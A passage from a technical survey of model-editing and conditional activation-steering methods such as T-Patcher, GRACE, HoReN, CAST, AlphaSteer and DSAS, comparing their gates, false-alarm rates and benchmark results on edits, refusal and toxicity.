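| An unrelated but similar query, (2, −1) | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0 |

Without a bias, the patch would activate on all three queries. A bias of −0.7 turns it off only for the unrelated query, while a bias of −1 would turn it off for all three. If the value were (0, 10), the patch with a bias of −0.7 would add (0, 3) for the mistake, (0, 2.6) for the paraphrase and nothing for the unrelated query.

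BERT and BART use a smoother function, GELU, whose output can be slightly negative. GELU turns the three scores into about 0.19, 0.16 and −0.05, so the unrelated query would get a push in the opposite direction, a quarter as strong as the correction. Training therefore lowers unrelated scores toward about −3, where GELU is close to zero.

Changing the bias moves all scores by the same amount, but training can also rotate the key. With the key (0.2, 0.6) and no bias, the scores are 1, 1.08 and −0.2, and the gap between the paraphrase and the unrelated query grows from 0.36 to 1.28. Rotating the key also gives lower losses than adding a bias of −0.7. With the original key, adding that bias lowers the exponential in the first memory loss from 1.82 to 0.90 (taking β = 0) but doubles the activation loss from 0.37 to 0.74. The rotated key lowers the same exponential to 0.82 and leaves the activation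 loss at 0.37.

The gate is still a flat boundary, and the patch fires on every query on one side of it. With the original key and a bias of −0.7, an unrelated query at (2.2, −0.4) would score 0.1 and activate the patch. The memory loss can prevent this only if the memory holds a similar query.

### Measuring a sequence of edits

Most earlier work corrected one mistake, measured the result and started again from the original model. Huang and colleagues proposed sequential editing, in which the model works through a stream of examples. When it gets one wrong, the editor corrects it, and the corrected model moves on to the next example. They used these measures:

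- **Success rate:** the share of edits after which the model immediately gives the right answer.
- **Generalization rate:** the share of paraphrases of the edited inputs that the model gets right immediately after the edit. The paraphrases come from translating the inputs into another language and back.
- **Edit retention:** the share of all edited inputs that the final model still gets right.
- **Training and test retention:** the final model's accuracy divided by the original model's, on a sample of the training data and on the test set.

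The last two measures can miss damage because they compare only overall accuracy. A patch that breaks ten right answers and fixes ten wrong ones gets a perfect score. The measures also don't count changes from one wrong answer to another, which matters because the question-answering model got only 23.1% of its test questions right before patching. Later researchers mostly measure locality more strictly, by checking whether answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

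### Results on BERT and BART

The original experiments used small models that are now mainly of historical interest. BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, judged whether claims were true, and BART-base, with 139 million, answered factual questions from a dataset called zsRE. Both had been fine-tuned for their task. Huang and colleagues ran 20 separate streams per task, with an average of about 63 mistakes per stream for BERT and 139 for BART. These are the results for question answering:

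| Method | Success | Generalization | Edit retention | Test retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights on each mistake | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.910 |
| MEND | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| SERA | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.901 |
| T-Patcher | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.996 |
| T-Patcher without memory loss | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.154 |

MEND uses a second network to predict how the weights should change. It worked for the first few edits and then failed, probably because it had been trained to edit only the original weights. SERA stores every correction and returns the stored answer when a classifier labels a new input as similar. It handled paraphrases better than T-Patcher but damaged more of the other answers. On fact-checking, T-Patcher again had a generalization rate of 0.82, with complete edit and test retention.

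Without the memory loss (last row), patches fired on many unrelated questions, and test accuracy fell from 23.1% to under 4%. The generalization rate rose to 0.94 because a gate that opens for almost anything also opens for paraphrases. With the memory loss, a patch's average activation was 6.78 on its own mistake, 0.00 on earlier mistakes and 0.10 on mistakes from random test questions. Reducing the memory from 40,000 examples to 5,000 made little difference.

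Huang and colleagues also ran all the question-answering data as a single stream. The original model made 2,766 mistakes on it, but T-Patcher needed 2,308 edits, so earlier patches must have prevented some later errors. The final model got 97% of the edited questions right and retained 94.8% of the original test accuracy. Fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to other outputs retained slightly more test accuracy (97.4%) but kept only 14% of the corrections. T-Patcher's loss of test accuracy grew roughly in proportion to the number of edits, from 0.4% after about 139 to 5.2% after 2,308.

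The patches made the model 4.5% larger. Each one has 768 + 1 + 768 = 1,537 numbers, so there were about 4,100 patches, or 1.8 per edit. They more than doubled the size of the last feed-forward layer, which originally had 3,072 neurons. Huang and colleagues recommend patches as a quick fix. Once enough mistakes have accumulated, the operator can fine-tune the original model on all of them and remove the patches.

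### Why the last layer, and what that rules out

T-Patcher adds its neurons to the last feed-forward layer because no later layer can cancel their effect. This also speeds up training, since the computer can store the results of earlier layers and reuse them at every step. When Huang and colleagues patched each of BART's six decoder layers in turn, patches in the lowest two were ineffective, perhaps because a patch there affects every token in the sequence. From the third layer to the sixth, the generalization rate rose from 0.74 to 0.81.

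The disadvantage is that no later layer can use the correction. The patch's value goes almost directly into the scores for the next token, so the patch can make the model output "Michigan" but can't make the underlying fact available for further reasoning. Attention heads at later positions can't use the patch's output either, so the correction reaches them only if the model has written it out as text.

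*Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. One edit changed Watts Humphrey's university to the University of Michigan. The edited model should then also answer "Ann Arbor" when asked where Humphrey lived as a student. On such questions, which need one further step of reasoning, T-Patcher scored 3.1%, while ROME, which overwrites weights at an earlier layer, scored 50.9%. When the question used another name for the same subject, T-Patcher scored 96.7% and ROME scored 37.4%.

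*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for T-Patcher on a newer model, Qwen3 8B. T-Patcher raised accuracy on paraphrased zsRE questions from 38.0% to 86.8%. On MQuAKE, whose questions require several steps, accuracy was 25.0% before editing and 25.3% after. ROME, which edits an earlier layer, did no better on MQuAKE, with 23.9%, so editing an earlier layer doesn't guarantee that the model can reason with the new fact.

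### Tests on larger models

Yao and colleagues also made single edits to GPT-J and T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters. T-Patcher's results varied widely:

| Model and dataset | Edited question right | Paraphrase right | Other answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, zsRE | 97.1% | 95.0% | 96.2% |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 100.0% | 84.0% | 8.4% |
| T5-XL, zsRE | 30.5% | 30.5% | 77.1% |
| T5-XL, CounterFact | 80.3% | 21.7% | 85.1% |

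To measure unwanted changes, zsRE uses questions from a separate collection, while CounterFact uses facts of the same kind as the edited one. GPT-J's patches therefore stayed inactive on distant questions but fired on nearby ones, as the patch in the worked example did on the query at (2, −1) before the bias turned it off.

Yao and colleagues suggest that T-Patcher did badly on T5 because it patches only the decoder, and the encoder, which reads the question, may still hold the old fact. This can't be the whole explanation, because T-Patcher worked well on BART, which also has an encoder. BART had been fine-tuned on the same dataset that supplied the edits, which may have made it easier to correct.

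Long sequences of edits were much more damaging in Llama 2 7B than in BART. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Lifelong Knowledge Editing for LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Continuous Prompt Learning*, reported these scores for T-Patcher on zsRE:

| Number of edits | Edited questions right | Paraphrases right | Other answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% | 84.0% | 86.3% |
| 10 | 57.3% | 52.4% | 36.7% |
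| 100 | 46.1% | 41.2% | 9.7% |
| 1,000 | 44.7% | 41.4% | 4.4% |
| 10,000 | 37.5% | 33.6% | 3.9% |

After 1,000 edits, the model's average score on four general benchmarks had fallen from 37.7 to 19.2. On the three multiple-choice tests, it was about as accurate as random guessing, and on the fourth, a reading-comprehension test, it scored below 1%. After 10,000 edits, the model took only about 4% longer to answer than models edited by methods that add no neurons.

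A gate must be extremely selective to keep unrelated answers unchanged over a long sequence of edits. If each edit independently leaves 99% of them unchanged, only 37% are unchanged after 100 edits. To keep 95% unchanged after 1,000 edits, each edit may change no more than about one in 20,000, whereas the first edit here changed 14%.

It is unclear why the gates worked so much better in BART. In the original experiments, the stored queries and the test questions came from the same dataset, so the memory loss had trained the patches on the same kind of input as the test. A general-purpose model receives far more varied inputs, and 40,000 stored examples may not cover them. The amount of training may also have differed. An edit took about 6 seconds in the Llama 2 experiments and about three minutes in those of Yao and colleagues, though differences in hardware and code could explain some of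 the gap. Yao and colleagues also found T-Patcher generally stable over a sequence of edits, so the collapse in Llama 2 may not occur in every model and implementation.

*UniEdit* (2025), a benchmark of 311,000 edits drawn from the database Wikidata, reports less extreme scores, since its main results are for single edits. In Llama 3.1 8B, T-Patcher scored 73.0% on the edited facts and left 83.3% of other answers intact. On related questions, which include paraphrases, reversed facts and chains of several facts, it scored 49.8%, slightly less than the unedited model's 51.8%.

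### What happens when the model writes freely

Many tests of model editing use teacher forcing, which makes editing methods look better than they are. The model receives the correct beginning of the answer at every position, so an early error can't affect later predictions. If it predicts each token correctly 90% of the time when given the right beginning, its average score per token is 90%, but it writes a four-token answer without error only about 66% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Researchers also often cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hides anything the model would have written next. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) describes teacher forcing at test time as a potential data leak, and *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats free generation as a core test.

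The original T-Patcher scores should be less inflated than most, because Huang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched completely. A model that predicts every token correctly under teacher forcing will also write the whole answer correctly on its own if it always picks the most likely token.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured the difference for six other editors. They let the models write until they stopped naturally and had another language model judge the answers. Average success on single edits was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in the usual tests. Success fell most for GRACE and WISE, which, like T-Patcher, add components and leave the original weights unchanged. On Llama 2 7B, it dropped from 98.3% to 1.2% for GRACE and from 99.8% to 21.6% for WISE, mainly because the models gave the right answer and then continued with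 false statements.

In Llama 3 8B, putting instructions before the question lowered GRACE's score from 99.8% to 41.2%, even with teacher forcing. T-Patcher might have the same problem, since its gate also depends on a hidden state that changes with the prompt.

There seems to be no full test of T-Patcher under free generation, but *UniEdit* prints three sample outputs from GPT2-XL, a 2019 model. After an edit placing a nebula in the constellation Cepheus, the model wrote "Cepheus" and then kept repeating its abbreviation, "(Cep)". After an edit about a drawing by Max Beckmann, whose full name includes Carl Friedrich, it repeated "Carl Friedrich" without ever giving the surname. The third answer was fluent and correct.

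Teacher forcing during training could explain the loops. Each patch learns to promote one token at one position of the correct answer, and training includes no examples of what should follow the answer. If the hidden state after "(Cep)" resembles the one before it, the same patch fires again.

The scoring method determines how much such loops count against an editor. In *Knowledge Updating?*, He, Song and Sun (2025) accepted any output that contained the right answer within its first 30 tokens, and GRACE scored above 90% on edited questions in Llama 2. Yang and colleagues measured 1.2% in the same model. The two teams used different questions and prompts, but part of the gap probably comes from how they treated text after the answer. The endless "(Cep)" would count as a success under the more lenient rule.

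## Interventions that act only when a condition is met

T-Patcher's gate was too permissive in Llama 2, where patches changed more and more unrelated answers as edits accumulated. Every conditional intervention is prone to errors like this because its gate has to detect which inputs need steering, and it sometimes steers inputs that don't need it or misses inputs that do.

### Why most openings of a gate can be mistaken

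Suppose that 1% of inputs need steering, and that a gate opens for 95% of those and for 2% of the rest. Of 10,000 inputs, 100 need steering and 9,900 don't:

| | Gate opens | Gate stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| Needs steering (100) | 95 | 5 |
| Doesn't need steering (9,900) | 198 | 9,702 |

The gate opens 293 times, and 198 of those openings (68%) are mistakes. Catching all 100 inputs that should open it would only reduce that share to 66%. The false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.96% for most openings to be correct, and to about 0.1% for 90% to be correct.

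Researchers often test gates on roughly equal numbers of inputs that do and don't need steering. With 100 of each, a gate might open correctly 95 times and wrongly twice. If only 1% of 10,000 inputs needed steering, the same gate would still open correctly about 95 times, but it would open wrongly 198 times. This is still far better than using no gate, since an ungated vector would affect all 9,900 inputs that don't need steering. How much the mistakes matter depends on the intervention. Making an answer slightly more polite is harmless, but a refusal leaves the user without an answer.

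Some methods check the condition once per input, while others check it repeatedly as the model generates text. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, for example, monitors selected attention heads while a model reasons, and corrects a head's output only when it deviates too far from the pattern of correct solutions. A third group acts on every token but varies the strength, which may come close to zero without reaching it.

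Deciding at each token whether to intervene allows finer control but gives the gate many more chances to be wrong. If the gate opens by mistake on one token in 1,000, independently each time, it will disturb 39% of 500-token answers at least once.

### CAST: one check on the prompt

Conditional Activation Steering (CAST) uses two vectors. The behaviour vector v is an ordinary steering vector, for refusal in the main experiments, and the condition vector c decides when to add it. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, define the rule as

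h' = h + f(s)·α·v

where s is the cosine similarity between the hidden state h and its projection onto c. The function f is 1 if s is on the chosen side of a threshold and 0 otherwise.

To find c for harmful prompts, the researchers generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with a harmless instruction. They recorded the average hidden state of each prompt, subtracted the overall mean, and set c to the direction along which the results varied most. They then searched for the layer, the threshold and the side of the threshold that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

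The side has to be part of the search because of how s works. The cosine between a vector and its own projection onto c simplifies to

s = |h·c| / (‖h‖·‖c‖)

which is the same whether h points along c or against it. In one model, Hermes 2 Pro, CAST steers when s at layer 7 is *below* 0.048, so harmful prompts score lower on the harm vector than harmless ones do. This can happen because the check uses the raw hidden state, without subtracting the mean. If harmless prompts have a typical cosine of −0.07 with c and harmful ones −0.03, the harmful prompts lie further along c, but the absolute value ranks them lower. (In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply a squashing function to the projection, which changes the exact numbers.)

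CAST makes this check once, while the model reads the prompt. If the condition holds, CAST adds the behaviour vector for every token of the answer. Otherwise, it never adds the vector, even if the answer turns harmful halfway through.

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. These are the refusal rates for four of them:

| Model | Harmful: no steering | Harmful: always steered | Harmful: CAST | Harmless: no steering | Harmless: always steered | Harmless: CAST |
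|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8% | 99.3% | 88.2% | 0.2% | 94.8% | 6.8% |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8% | 99.1% | 83.3% | 2.4% | 98.6% | 3.0% |
| Danube 3 | 46.2% | 77.1% | 69.8% | 0.6% | 46.0% | 1.8% |

We can estimate the gate's error rates from these numbers if we assume that Hermes refuses the harmful prompts the gate misses as often as it refused harmful prompts before the intervention. If the gate opens for a share t of harmful prompts, then 98.0·t + 19.3·(1 − t) = 83.3, which gives t = 81%. The same calculation for harmless prompts gives a share of 1.5%. For Zephyr, the estimates are 83% and 7%. If 1% of real requests were harmful, about 65% of the requests that open the gate would be harmless in Hermes and 89% in Zephyr.

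An operator can also combine conditions, steering toward refusal if a prompt matches either of two condition vectors, or flip the comparison so that the model refuses everything except, for example, health questions. Flipping worked even for kinds of prompts absent from training, and it worked best when the permitted topic was very different from the others. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) uses a condition to choose the sign of α, depending on whether the model is reading a valid or an invalid argument. The similarly titled *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* is about choosing coordinates. K-CAST, a variant of CAST, chose the sign of α much more effectively than the original in a small Llama model, raising accuracy by up to 15 points, but performed about the same as the original in a small Qwen model.

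### AlphaSteer: a vector that should vanish on harmless prompts

AlphaSteer replaces the threshold with a matrix. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, compute the change from the hidden state itself:

h' = h + λ·Δ·h

The matrix Δ is the product of two matrices, chosen so that Δ·h is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to a refusal vector r for malicious ones. The first matrix, P, keeps only the directions in which harmless hidden states have almost no component. The second is fitted by regression to turn P·h into r on malicious prompts.

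Suppose, in two dimensions, that harmless hidden states lie along the first axis, at points such as (2, 0) and (5, 0), and that the malicious states used for training have a second coordinate of about 2. P then keeps only the second coordinate, and the regression learns to add r multiplied by half of it. This adds all of r to a malicious state at (3, 2) and a twentieth of r to a harmless one at (4, 0.1). But it adds −0.5·r to a state at (4, −1), which pushes the model away from refusal, because a linear map has no threshold below which it adds nothing. Real harmless states also have at least a small component in nearly every direction, so Sheng and colleagues have to choose how small a component to treat as zero.

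In tests by Sheng and colleagues on Qwen2.5 7B, AlphaSteer raised the share of jailbreak attacks that failed from 20.6% to 97.3%, while CAST raised it to 67.3%. The average score on four tests of usefulness fell from 77.6 to 75.9 with AlphaSteer and to 30.1 with CAST. Most of CAST's loss came from the two mathematics tests, where it scored zero with all three models. The researchers think CAST's gate misclassified the mathematics problems as malicious prompts.

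False alarms are probably part of the reason, because a threshold on a single direction must classify every input, including kinds that appeared in neither training class. But they can't be the whole reason, because Llama 3.1 8B still solved 65% of grade-school problems when AlphaSteer's own refusal vector was added to every prompt. A gate that opened for every problem would therefore not by itself bring the score to zero. CAST's vector must also have been more damaging, at least as configured there. Luo and colleagues found a much smaller loss for CAST on the same test and model.

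### False alarms on nearby prompts

A harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one is a harder test than ordinary instructions or mathematics. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, collected cases in which a model had actually given dangerous help, 50 for each model. From each prompt they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and ten harmless neighbours. Five of the neighbours kept the prompt's structure but asked for something innocent, and five reused its dangerous words in an innocent question. The researchers then measured how often the steered model refused the harmful prompts and answered the harmless ones, along with its MMLU score:

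| Model and method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours answered | Change in MMLU, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no steering | 31.2% | 97.1% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, always steered | 88.4% | 47.8% | −6.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | −0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | −2.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B, no steering | 18.2% | 98.8% | – |
| Gemma 3 4B, always steered | 87.1% | 28.4% | −17.20 |
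| Gemma 3 4B, CAST | 58.5% | 76.8% | −0.52 |
| Gemma 3 4B, AlphaSteer | 65.8% | 94.8% | −10.20 |

With CAST, both models kept almost all of their MMLU score but stopped answering more than a fifth of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, CAST raised the refusal rate on harmless instructions by at most about seven percentage points. A gate's false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the inputs used to measure it.

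CAST also made different kinds of mistakes in the two models. In Llama, it mostly refused harmless prompts that were structured like a harmful one, and in Gemma, mostly those with dangerous words. AlphaSteer had the opposite weakness in Gemma. It accepted harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones but lost ten points on MMLU, as it did in Mistral 7B. Its protection covers the activation directions that its harmless training prompts use, and exam questions may use others. Both methods still did far less damage than always-on steering.

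### DSAS: learning how strongly to steer each token

Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS) adds a trained gate to any existing steering method. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, compute the gate for each token at each steered layer as

g(h) = σ(θ·h + b)

and use it to mix the original hidden state with the steered one:

h' = (1 − g(h))·h + g(h)·T(h)

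Here T is the steering method, and σ keeps the gate between 0 and 1. If T adds a vector αv, the formula becomes h' = h + g(h)·α·v. Suppose θ·h + b is 3 at a toxic token and −3 at a neutral one, so the gates are about 0.95 and 0.05. If α is doubled, the toxic token receives about 1.9 times the original αv, and the neutral token about 0.1 times. The gate therefore lets us use a steering strength that would ruin the text if every token received it in full.

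To train the gate against toxic language, the researchers used 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. With so few examples and thousands of coordinates, a classifier can separate the two sets by chance, so they first reduced the hidden states to five dimensions. They averaged the hidden states of each sentence because nobody had labelled the toxic words. In use, however, the gate classifies the hidden states of single tokens, which may be quite different from sentence averages. The gate takes little compute, about 2d operations per token and layer.

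The three other methods that they tested also adapt to the input. Besides CAST and AlphaSteer, they included MERA, which Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025) introduced in *To Steer or Not to Steer?* MERA sets its strength by how far the hidden state lies from the boundary of a linear classifier, and leaves the state alone when it has no confident correction. For each method, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues chose the settings with the least toxicity among those that raised perplexity by at most 5% and lowered MMLU by at most 3%. These are the toxicity scores of the resulting text:

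| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.50 | 18.53 | 29.39 |
| MERA | 13.23 | 4.61 | 15.28 |
| CAST | 11.46 | 14.07 | 11.13 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.42 | 6.89 | 16.32 |
| CAA | 13.67 | 4.51 | 14.19 |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.64 | 3.48 | 9.79 |
| LinEAS | 9.78 | 6.50 | 15.57 |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 3.98 | 2.26 | 12.80 |

LinEAS learns a scale and a shift for every coordinate. The fairest comparison is the same method with and without the DSAS gate, and the gate helped in all six cases. It lowered the toxicity of CAA by 23–37%. DSAS's lead over other conditional methods is less consistent. In the larger Qwen model, CAST beat LinEAS with DSAS and lost only to CAA with DSAS. In Gemma, plain CAA, which has no gate, beat all three older conditional methods, so a good vector at a moderate strength can evidently work better than a gate.

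Gating does not improve the output when steering is applied. In one demonstration, researchers steered a model away from bananas. With DSAS, a story that began "Once upon a time" continued normally, whereas plain CAA turned it into talk of computer code. But when the prompt was about a monkey that eats bananas, CAA with DSAS produced an incoherent continuation about a man who lives in a text file, with no mention of bananas.

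Gated steering also outperformed ungated steering in another experiment, which set the strength of ungated steering so that both had the same side effects. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) steered three models toward admitting that they didn't know the answer to a factual question. On questions where the model was wrong and uncertain, gated steering increased admissions by 29 percentage points in Llama, compared with 25 for ungated steering. The increases were 25 and 12 points in Qwen, and 17 and 15 in Gemma.

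### GRACE: a radius around each correction

Gates for factual corrections must be much narrower than gates for toxicity or harm, because each correction concerns a single fact. T-Patcher's gate opens for every input on one side of a flat boundary. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) introduced GRACE, whose gate opens only for inputs within a certain distance of a stored example.

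For each mistake, GRACE stores the hidden state that enters a chosen layer (the key), a trained replacement for the layer's output (the value), and a radius. On a new input, it finds the nearest key. If the distance to that key is smaller than the key's radius, the value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise, the layer runs as usual. In models that generate text, GRACE makes the replacement only at the last token of the prompt.

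In the worked example for T-Patcher, the mistake was at (2, 1), a paraphrase was at (1.8, 1.2), and an unrelated query at (2.2, −0.4) wrongly activated the patch. GRACE with a radius of 0.5 handles all three correctly, because the paraphrase is 0.28 away from the key and the unrelated query is 1.41 away.

Suppose the model then makes a mistake at (2.4, 1.3) that needs a different answer. This point is 0.5 away from the first key, so the two circles would overlap. GRACE adds a second key and sets both radii to half the distance, 0.25. The paraphrase is 0.28 away from the first key, so it is now outside the first circle, and the model repeats its old mistake on it. When a nearby mistake needs the same answer, GRACE enlarges the existing circle instead of adding a key.

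Merging keys keeps the memory small when many questions share an answer. After 1,000 corrections to a small question-answering model, GRACE held 137 keys. The model scored 0.96 out of 1 on the corrected questions, and its score on its original task fell only from 0.72 to 0.69.

### WISE: a second copy of a layer

*WISE* (2024) stores all its corrections in a copy of one feed-forward layer, called the side memory, and trains only this copy. For each input, a score computed from the layer's activations determines whether the model uses the original layer or the copy. To limit interference, WISE trains each group of corrections in a different random subset of the copy's weights, then merges the results.

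A false alarm may do less harm in WISE than in GRACE. WISE sends the input through a layer that is mostly the same as the original, whereas GRACE replaces one output with a value meant for a particular mistake. However, thousands of corrections in WISE have to share one set of weights.

### HoReN: 50,000 corrections

HoReN has the strongest published results over long sequences among the editors of this kind compared here. Fang, Xie and Ran (2026), in *HoReN*, kept GRACE's store of keys and values and changed how the gate matches an input to a key. They tested it on zsRE, the question-answering dataset used for T-Patcher. The table gives the results in Llama 3.1 8B after 1,000 edits, including AlphaEdit, which overwrites the model's weights and has no gate:

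| Editor | Edited questions right | Paraphrases right | Other answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 99% | 5% | 100% |
| WISE | 62% | 59% | 99% |
| AlphaEdit | 97% | 92% | 74% |
| HoReN | 99% | 93% | 99% |

GRACE's gate almost never opened by mistake, but it failed to open for nearly every paraphrase. Fang and colleagues attribute these failures to its use of Euclidean distance, which changes when rephrasing a question makes the hidden-state vector longer or shorter, even if the vector's direction stays the same.

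HoReN therefore scales all keys and queries to length 1 and compares only their directions. Before the comparison, it also moves the query q part of the way toward the keys it most resembles:

p = softmax(β·q·Kᵀ)

new q = normalise((1 − γ)·q + γ·normalise(p·K))

K is the list of keys. Softmax turns the similarities into weights that sum to one. β controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the closest key, and γ sets how far the query moves. The gate opens if the cosine similarity between the new query and the closest key exceeds a threshold.

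For example, if the keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), a paraphrase of the first might produce the query (0.87, 0.5). Its cosine with the first key is 0.87, so a gate with a threshold of 0.9 would stay closed. With β = 5 and γ = 0.5, the weights are 0.86 and 0.14, and the query moves to about (0.94, 0.33), which is close enough to the first key to open the gate.

An unrelated question that started at the same point would move just as far. HoReN relies on unrelated questions being about equally dissimilar to all the keys, which spreads the weights out and gives the query no clear direction in which to move. HoReN takes only one step because repeating it would undo this protection. Fang and colleagues prove that the standard version of the procedure, run to its end, draws every query to a point determined by the stored keys.

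After 50,000 edits, all three of HoReN's scores were still above 89%. Their geometric mean stayed at 0.93 or higher, while WISE's fell to 0.51 and AlphaEdit's had fallen to 0.08 by 10,000 edits. By the same arithmetic as for T-Patcher, if 89% of unrelated answers are intact after 50,000 edits, each edit changed fewer than one in 400,000 of them on average.

The unrelated questions in zsRE are quite different from the edited ones, so they are an easy test for false alarms, as ordinary instructions were for CAST. Fang and colleagues also report gains on WikiBigEdit, where the other questions share subjects and relations with the edited facts. Good scores on these tests don't guarantee good free-form answers, on which GRACE and WISE did badly.

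Papers report different results for GRACE on Llama 3. *MEMOIR* (2025) found that GRACE answered 28% of paraphrased questions correctly after 15,000 edits, whereas Fang and colleagues found 2% after 1,000. Differences in the radius, the layer or the scoring could explain the gap. MEMOIR's own method answered 87% of edited questions and 78% of paraphrases correctly after 15,000 edits, and left 98% of other answers unchanged.

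Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) also reached 50,000 edits in *LadderEdit*, but they studied how to store them. Their method keeps a separate small LoRA update for each edit and compresses it as far as the edit allows, which takes 5.2 times less memory than storing the full updates. In the main tests, they matched every question to its edit in advance. The results therefore show that the stored updates still work when the right one is selected, but they don't test the selection step, where GRACE failed.

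### Features that trigger their own removal

A sparse autoencoder feature can serve as both the gate and the thing that the intervention changes. In a simple autoencoder, the activation of feature f is

z_f = max(0, w_f·h + b_f)

and removing the feature from the hidden state gives

h' = h − z_f·d_f

where d_f is the feature's direction. Wherever the feature is inactive, z_f is zero and the hidden state stays exactly as it was. Setting a feature to a high value, by contrast, changes nearly every token.

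The formula is the same as for a T-Patcher patch with key w_f, bias b_f and value −d_f. However, a patch's gate is trained on one mistake, while the autoencoder's gates are not trained for any particular use.

Conditional interventions can be used for unlearning, which aims to make a model behave as if it had never learned a subject, such as how to make biological weapons. A dynamic guardrail monitors a few features that respond to the subject and suppresses them when they become active, without changing the weights. To avoid reacting to a stray word, it can act only if the features are active on a certain share of the prompt's tokens. The intervention is sparse in that it changes few features and acts on few inputs, but the resulting change to the residual stream is still dense.

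A false alarm changes the model's activations more if the intervention forces a feature to a negative value than if it removes the feature. Suppose the feature has an activation of 40 in a passage about pathogens and 0.1 in a yoghurt recipe. Removing the feature subtracts 40·d_f from the first and only 0.1·d_f from the second. Setting it to −20 whenever it is active subtracts 60·d_f and 20.1·d_f, so the change to the recipe is about a third as large as the change to the pathogen passage. A negative value may suppress the subject more thoroughly, but it needs a stricter condition for intervening.

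Misses are harder to prevent. If the autoencoder has divided the subject among many features, or if the chosen features respond only to English text, the model can still output information about the subject.

Features can also control an intervention that changes more than those features. *Dr. No* (2026) describes a method for making models that read both images and text decline questions they can't answer. At the last token of the prompt, one version averages the activations of several features associated with abstaining, then uses that average to set the steering strength for the whole prompt. On mathematics questions, the gains were largest where the unsteered model had abstained least.

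### Steering random tokens

Bernoulli sparse steering, the method in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, also skips some tokens, but it isn't conditional. It adds the steering vector to each token with probability p, regardless of the text. It is as likely to steer a token that doesn't need it as one that does, so its detection rate and false-alarm rate are both p. If 1% of tokens needed steering, on average 99% of the steered tokens would be ones that didn't, whatever the value of p.

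Steering randomly chosen tokens works because the target behaviour doesn't require steering at every token. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half of the tokens kept more than 95% of the reduction in toxicity. Making the text sound fearful or sad required steering more tokens, and steering 70% kept over 75% of the effect. One likely reason is that attention heads carry information from steered tokens to later ones, so steering partly affects the skipped tokens too.

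Steering only the first tokens was less effective than steering random ones. In this second version, a single coin flip decided whether to steer the first tokens (32 or 64 of them) or none. At p = 0.5, steering random tokens made Llama's text about twice as fearful as steering the first 32 tokens half of the time.

The saving is in fluency rather than computation, because adding a vector costs next to nothing.

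It is less clear whether skipping tokens is better than steering all of them more gently. Steering half of the tokens halves the average steering strength, and so does halving α on every token. The main comparison kept α at the value chosen for full steering, which may have been higher than necessary. If halving α also kept 95% of the effect and preserved as much fluency, skipping tokens at random would have no advantage.

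## Dense, sparse and conditional interventions compared

Six methods give different answers to the questions of which coordinates an intervention changes, which inputs it acts on, what sets the size of the change, and what someone has to train or compute:

| Method | Coordinates changed | Inputs acted on | What sets the size | What it takes to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector (CAA) | All d entries of the residual stream | All | A strength the user chooses | An average over contrastive pairs |
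| SADI | K selected activations | All | The strength times the current activation | A mask, and a search for K and the strength |
| LLM-CAS | The neurons its mask selects | All, with a separate choice for each | The policy's choice and the mask | Two policy networks and a mask template |
| T-Patcher | Nearly all d entries | Those that activate the patch | The new neuron's activation | A key, a bias and a value per mistake |
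| Few neurons (DSI) | Often 64 entries of attention-head outputs | All | A trained scale for each neuron | A repeated search for neurons and scales |
| Conditional vector (CAST) | All d entries | Prompts on one side of a threshold | A strength the user chooses | Two vectors and a threshold |

Whether a method is dense or sparse is independent of whether it is conditional. In the residual stream, a T-Patcher patch is dense and conditional, since it changes almost every entry but only when its gate opens. The hidden-state version of SADI is sparse and always on, since it changes K entries on every input. CAA is dense and always on. None of the six methods is both sparse and conditional in the residual stream, but it would be easy to build one by applying SADI's mask only to prompts that pass CAST's test.

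### AxBench and its ranking in January 2025

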